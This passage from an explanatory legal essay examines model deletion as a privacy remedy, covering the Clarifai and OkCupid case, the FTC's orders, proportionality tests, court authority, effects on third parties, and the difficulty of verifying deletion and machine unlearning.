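Clarifai says it deleted them anyway. Reuters saw a document in which the company certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 Clarifai told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models it had built from the photos and had never shared the data with anyone else.

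The settlement did not require the certification, and Clarifai's reason for giving it is not publicly known. The company may have acted at the FTC's request, because of political pressure, or to get rid of photos that had become an embarrassment. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction," criticized the FTC for settling without it, and spoke of "plugging gaps" the agency had left. That last remark suggests that Trahan's office had pressed for the statement about the models, but it does not explain why Clarifai had given the certification nine days earlier.

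If Clarifai's statements are accurate, OkCupid's users got, without an order, much of what Li's argument would have given them, but more than eleven years after the transfer. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. It has sold face recognition and worked for the US military, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) pointed out that it is unknown whether customers or later models still retain anything derived from the photos.

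The settlement also gives other companies little reason to behave differently. OkCupid's only financial loss under it was the cost of compliance, and Clarifai could have kept its models without violating it. A developer offered a similar set of photos today could reasonably expect to use them for years before anyone objected, and even then might have no legal duty to give up the models.

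## The limits of model deletion: proportion, legal authority and proof

Li concedes that model deletion "could harm smaller companies and potentially chill innovation" (p. 504). A large company that loses a model can probably afford to train another, but a small one may have a single product and no money to rebuild it. The chilling effect could reach companies that have broken no law, because a developer who can't trace every item in a training set might decide not to build the model.

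The wording of the FTC's orders makes both problems worse, because most of them cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data at issue. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, since one unlawful item in the training set is enough to require deleting the model. The rule applies regardless of how much the item contributed, whether the company knew about it, or whether the model is harming anyone.

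### Two models under the same clause

Suppose two companies each obtain a million photographs unlawfully. The first trains a face recognition model on those photographs alone. The second mixes its own into a training set of 10 billion images.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful share of the training data | 100% | 0.01% |
| Value of the model, after costs | $10 million | $1 billion |
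| Loss if the company must delete the model | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Gain from the unlawful photographs, if every image adds equal value | $10 million | $100,000 |

True disgorgement would take the amounts in the last row. Deletion takes that same amount from the first company. But the second company loses 10,000 times what it gained, and 100 times what the first company loses for the same violation.

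The ratios can be even more extreme for large language models. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the text on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using the plays had been unlawful, the clause would require OpenAI to destroy a model that customers mostly use for other things, such as computer code and translations. It would require the same if OpenAI had unlawfully used a 500-word blog post.

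A penalty larger than the gain can still be reasonable, because regulators don't catch every violator. If they catch one in ten, a penalty of ten times the gain makes the violation unprofitable on average. By the same reasoning, the second company's loss would be the right size only if regulators caught one violator in 10,000.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders were arguably proportionate, because companies such as Cambridge Analytica had built specialized models that relied heavily on the data at issue. Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to applying the same terms to a large general-purpose model.

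Li could reply that the argument is about harm, whereas the table measures gain. If the million photographs were medical images with patients' names on them, and the second company's model could reproduce them, the other images in the training set would not lessen the harm to the patients.

But that reply also limits the remedy. If nobody can extract the images, and the model would make the same inferences without them, destroying the model would do little for the patients. On Li's reasoning, the second company should then keep its model, even though the clause would require the company to destroy it.

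### A test for proportion

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court first estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court should consider how culpable the company was, how the hardships compare, and whether a milder order would work.

A company's culpability could justify deleting its model even when the data added little value. A company that relied on a supplier's false assurance would have a much stronger claim to keep its model than one that repeatedly ignored a known violation.

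Wilf-Townsend borrows from property law to assess the balance of hardships. When a landowner mistakenly puts up a building that extends slightly onto a neighbor's land, and removing it would be very expensive, courts usually let it stand and make its owner pay the neighbor. The second company might be in a similar position if it had not known that the photographs were unlawful. It would lose that protection if the model posed a serious continuing threat to the people in them. The court should also consider outsiders, including businesses that depend on the model and other people whose privacy it invades.

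The law professor Margot Kaminski, reviewing the proposal for Jotwell in 2025, objected to its first step, in which a court has to work out what share of a model's value came from particular data. One advantage of model deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation. Kaminski thinks the first step could undo much of that benefit by bringing back a valuation problem.

Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate of the data's contribution is often enough. We can tell without an exact figure that one novel contributes little to GPT-4. Rough estimates work at the extremes, but many companies train a general model further on a small, specialized dataset. If that dataset is unlawful, it may be a tiny fraction of all the training data and still be the reason customers buy the product.

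Even a real case involving a small company, such as Everalbum, can be difficult. Wilf-Townsend infers that much of the value of Everalbum's models came from users' photos, since the other images were publicly available to competitors. But the photos in the commercial model came from users who had turned face recognition on, so a court would first have to decide which of those photos had been used unlawfully. Research on training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples affect a model's behavior, could eventually help. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss it alongside other alternatives to deletion.

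Li's reasoning suggests that a court should ask about harm first. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, a court can order the destruction of a model built mostly on unlawful data without asking much about whether the model is still harming anyone. That approach suits a remedy for unlawful gain. For a remedy aimed at the algorithmic shadow, the court would start with what the model can reveal or infer, and would consider the model's value only in deciding whether the loss from stopping that harm was excessive.

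### Whether a court would uphold an order

By 2025 the FTC had not had to defend in court its authority to order model deletion. Goland (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, traces the remedy to the agency's broad authority to "order relief reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". An order to destroy the second company's model over 0.01% of its data would be hard to describe as reasonably tailored.

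When the FTC goes to court, it can ask for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this section does not let a court make a defendant give up past profits or compensate customers. A lower court had ordered the defendant, a payday lender, to pay about $1.27 billion. Because commissioners call model deletion "disgorgement", it looks vulnerable to the same ruling.

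Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's authority to order model deletion would survive. The Court left injunctions in place as long as they are forward-looking and do not order payment. A model-deletion order transfers no money and prevents the company from using the model in future. The FTC would still have to show that an injunction was in the public interest and that the balance of hardships supported it, but unlike a private plaintiff it would not have to prove irreparable injury.

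A company could quote the commissioners' statements about unlawful gain to argue that the order punished past conduct. The FTC's best answer would be Li's argument that the model is still causing harm and the order would stop it. To support that argument, the FTC would need evidence about what the particular model retains or does. It has not had to produce such evidence in its settlements.

Kaminski adds that the FTC used model deletion more often after the Supreme Court took away monetary remedies in April 2021, and suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement. This may help explain the increase, but it can't explain the remedy's origin, since the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement both came before the Court's decision. A judge who saw deletion as a substitute for the lost monetary remedies might be less willing to approve it.

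### Who loses when a model is deleted

Even a lawful and proportionate order may affect the wrong people. Christina Lee's objection, as Kaminski describes it, is that several companies may be involved in making an AI product, and deleting a model may do little to the company that broke the law if a different company holds the model. One company may collect the data, another train a general model on it, a third adapt the model and a fourth sell the result.

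A data supplier, for example, could collect photographs illegally and sell them to a developer who believed they were lawful. If the model were deleted, the developer would lose its investment and the supplier would keep its fee. In the OkCupid case, too, one company had made the promises to users and another had the models.

Lee's second concern is for innocent users of a shared model. Many businesses build on the same large "foundation models" instead of training their own. If a court ordered a developer to destroy one, a hospital might lose a transcription tool that had nothing to do with the unlawful data. Lee accepts that deletion could still be justified if the offense was egregious or the potential harm very great, but does not expect many such cases.

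The objection is strong against automatic deletion but weaker against deletion after a court has considered the harm. A hospital's reliance on a tool is a reason to allow time for a replacement, but it doesn't give the hospital a permanent right to a model that discloses other people's records.

Product recalls offer a more gradual approach. Lee points out that a recall can begin with a warning or a minor repair and progress to refunds and a halt in sales. A regulator could similarly require a developer to fix a model, restrict its use or withdraw it, depending on the danger.

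None of these orders would work well once a developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. A court could order Meta to delete its copy, but the order would not normally bind the many other people who have one. The shadow would remain in their copies, and the order would mainly penalize Meta.

### What an individual right would change

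Li's proposed right could help plaintiffs in American privacy cases, where courts often struggle to put a dollar value on the loss. Wilf-Townsend notes that a request to stop a continuing harm may succeed where a claim for damages would not, though the plaintiff would still need a valid legal claim.

This would give each person too much bargaining power. Suppose someone whose photograph is among the second company's 10 billion images sues, and the company thinks there is a 1% chance that a court will order deletion. Its expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The company could rationally pay almost that much to settle, even if the photograph had added nothing to the model and caused no harm.

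Wilf-Townsend calls this a holdup problem and compares it to a tax on the developer's existence. The leverage comes from the same exposure that Li expected to make companies more careful, so a legislature could not remove all of the leverage without weakening the deterrent.

Private plaintiffs have already begun asking for model deletion under copyright law. The New York Times asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. In early 2024, the law professor Pamela Samuelson counted 16 generative AI copyright complaints, four of which explicitly asked for models to be destroyed. The Copyright Act says that a court "may" order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies, so a winning plaintiff is not automatically entitled to it. A privacy statute could give judges the same discretion, which would reduce the leverage of people with trivial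 claims.

In a private dispute, the winner can also accept money and let the company keep the model, a compromise that a public agency might consider improper. Wilf-Townsend sees this as an advantage because it avoids destroying something valuable. It fits Li's purpose less well, since paying one person leaves everyone else's data in the model. Those people could bring their own claims, and the company might have to pay repeatedly to keep its model. A class action would let a court consider their interests together.

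Legislators could instead create a narrower right that lets people demand that a company remove the effect of their data from a model. The company would have to delete the model only if it could not show that it had done so. That would limit the holdup problem only if companies had a reliable way to remove the data's effect and prove it.

### Proving deletion and trying to avoid it

It is hard to prove that no copy of a deleted model remains. The FTC has relied mainly on sworn statements. A better check would begin before the deletion, with a full inventory of the company's models, the data used to train each one, and everyone who had received a copy. An independent examiner could compare the inventory with the company's storage and training records. The examiner would also need to look for newer models built from the old ones.

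Verifying machine unlearning is harder still, because the company keeps a model. In the earlier example, removing the 30 from the data changed the average from 10 to 5. But a 30 and five zeros also average 5, so an examiner who sees only the 5 can't tell whether a 30 went into it. Thudi and colleagues (2022) made the equivalent point about neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Different datasets can produce the same model, so its weights alone cannot prove that the company removed anything, and the examiner has to audit the unlearning procedure.

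If a model reproduces a deleted record during testing, the unlearning did not work. An examiner who finds no deleted records still cannot conclude that it worked, because a different question might have produced one.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad divide unlearning methods into three groups in *Forget Me Not?* (2026). Structural removal tries to eliminate the data's influence exactly, often by retraining all or part of the model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to get close to that result. Output suppression leaves the information in the model and tries to stop users from seeing it, for example with a filter. Structural removal offers the strongest guarantees but can take a lot of computing power. The other two need less but often fall short of what strict deletion laws require.

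The tests they and Wilf-Townsend cite support that caution. *MUSE* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that unlearning methods for language models generally failed to prevent privacy leaks and could make the models perform worse. An earlier study, *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), showed that someone who can compare a model before and after unlearning may learn more about the deleted data. In the example of the averages, the original five numbers average 10 and so add up to 50, while the remaining four average 5 and add up to 20, so the deleted number must be 30. Unlearning can therefore expose the record it was meant to protect if an old copy of the model is still in circulation.

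In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (December 2024), Cooper and colleagues argued that removing information from a model's weights does not guarantee that the model will never produce something similar. The model may infer the same fact from other data, or a user may supply the missing information in a prompt.

Hutson and colleagues see such remaining traces as a threat to people's control over their information, even when a model meets the formal standard for unlearning. This view goes further than Li's idea of a shadow. If the model is indistinguishable from one that never saw a person's data, anything it can still infer about that person comes from other sources. The person may have good reason to object to the inference, but removing their data again would not prevent it.

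In a talk for the University of Washington School of Law, Hutson said that output suppression is very cheap and can be adapted to different jurisdictions, but lets a company that collected data illegally keep benefiting from the model it trained. Hutson and colleagues therefore treat unlearning as a partial remedy and would match the severity of an order to the harm or the violation. Targeted unlearning might be enough for a limited problem, while a serious one could still justify destroying the model.

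For the second company, an order to retrain without the million photographs would currently give the people in them the strongest assurance. The company could keep records of the new training run for an examiner to inspect, and would then delete the old model. Retraining could take nearly as much computing as starting again after an ordinary deletion order. The company would save mainly by being allowed to keep the old model in service until the new one was ready, which would protect its customers but prolong any harm to the people in the photographs.
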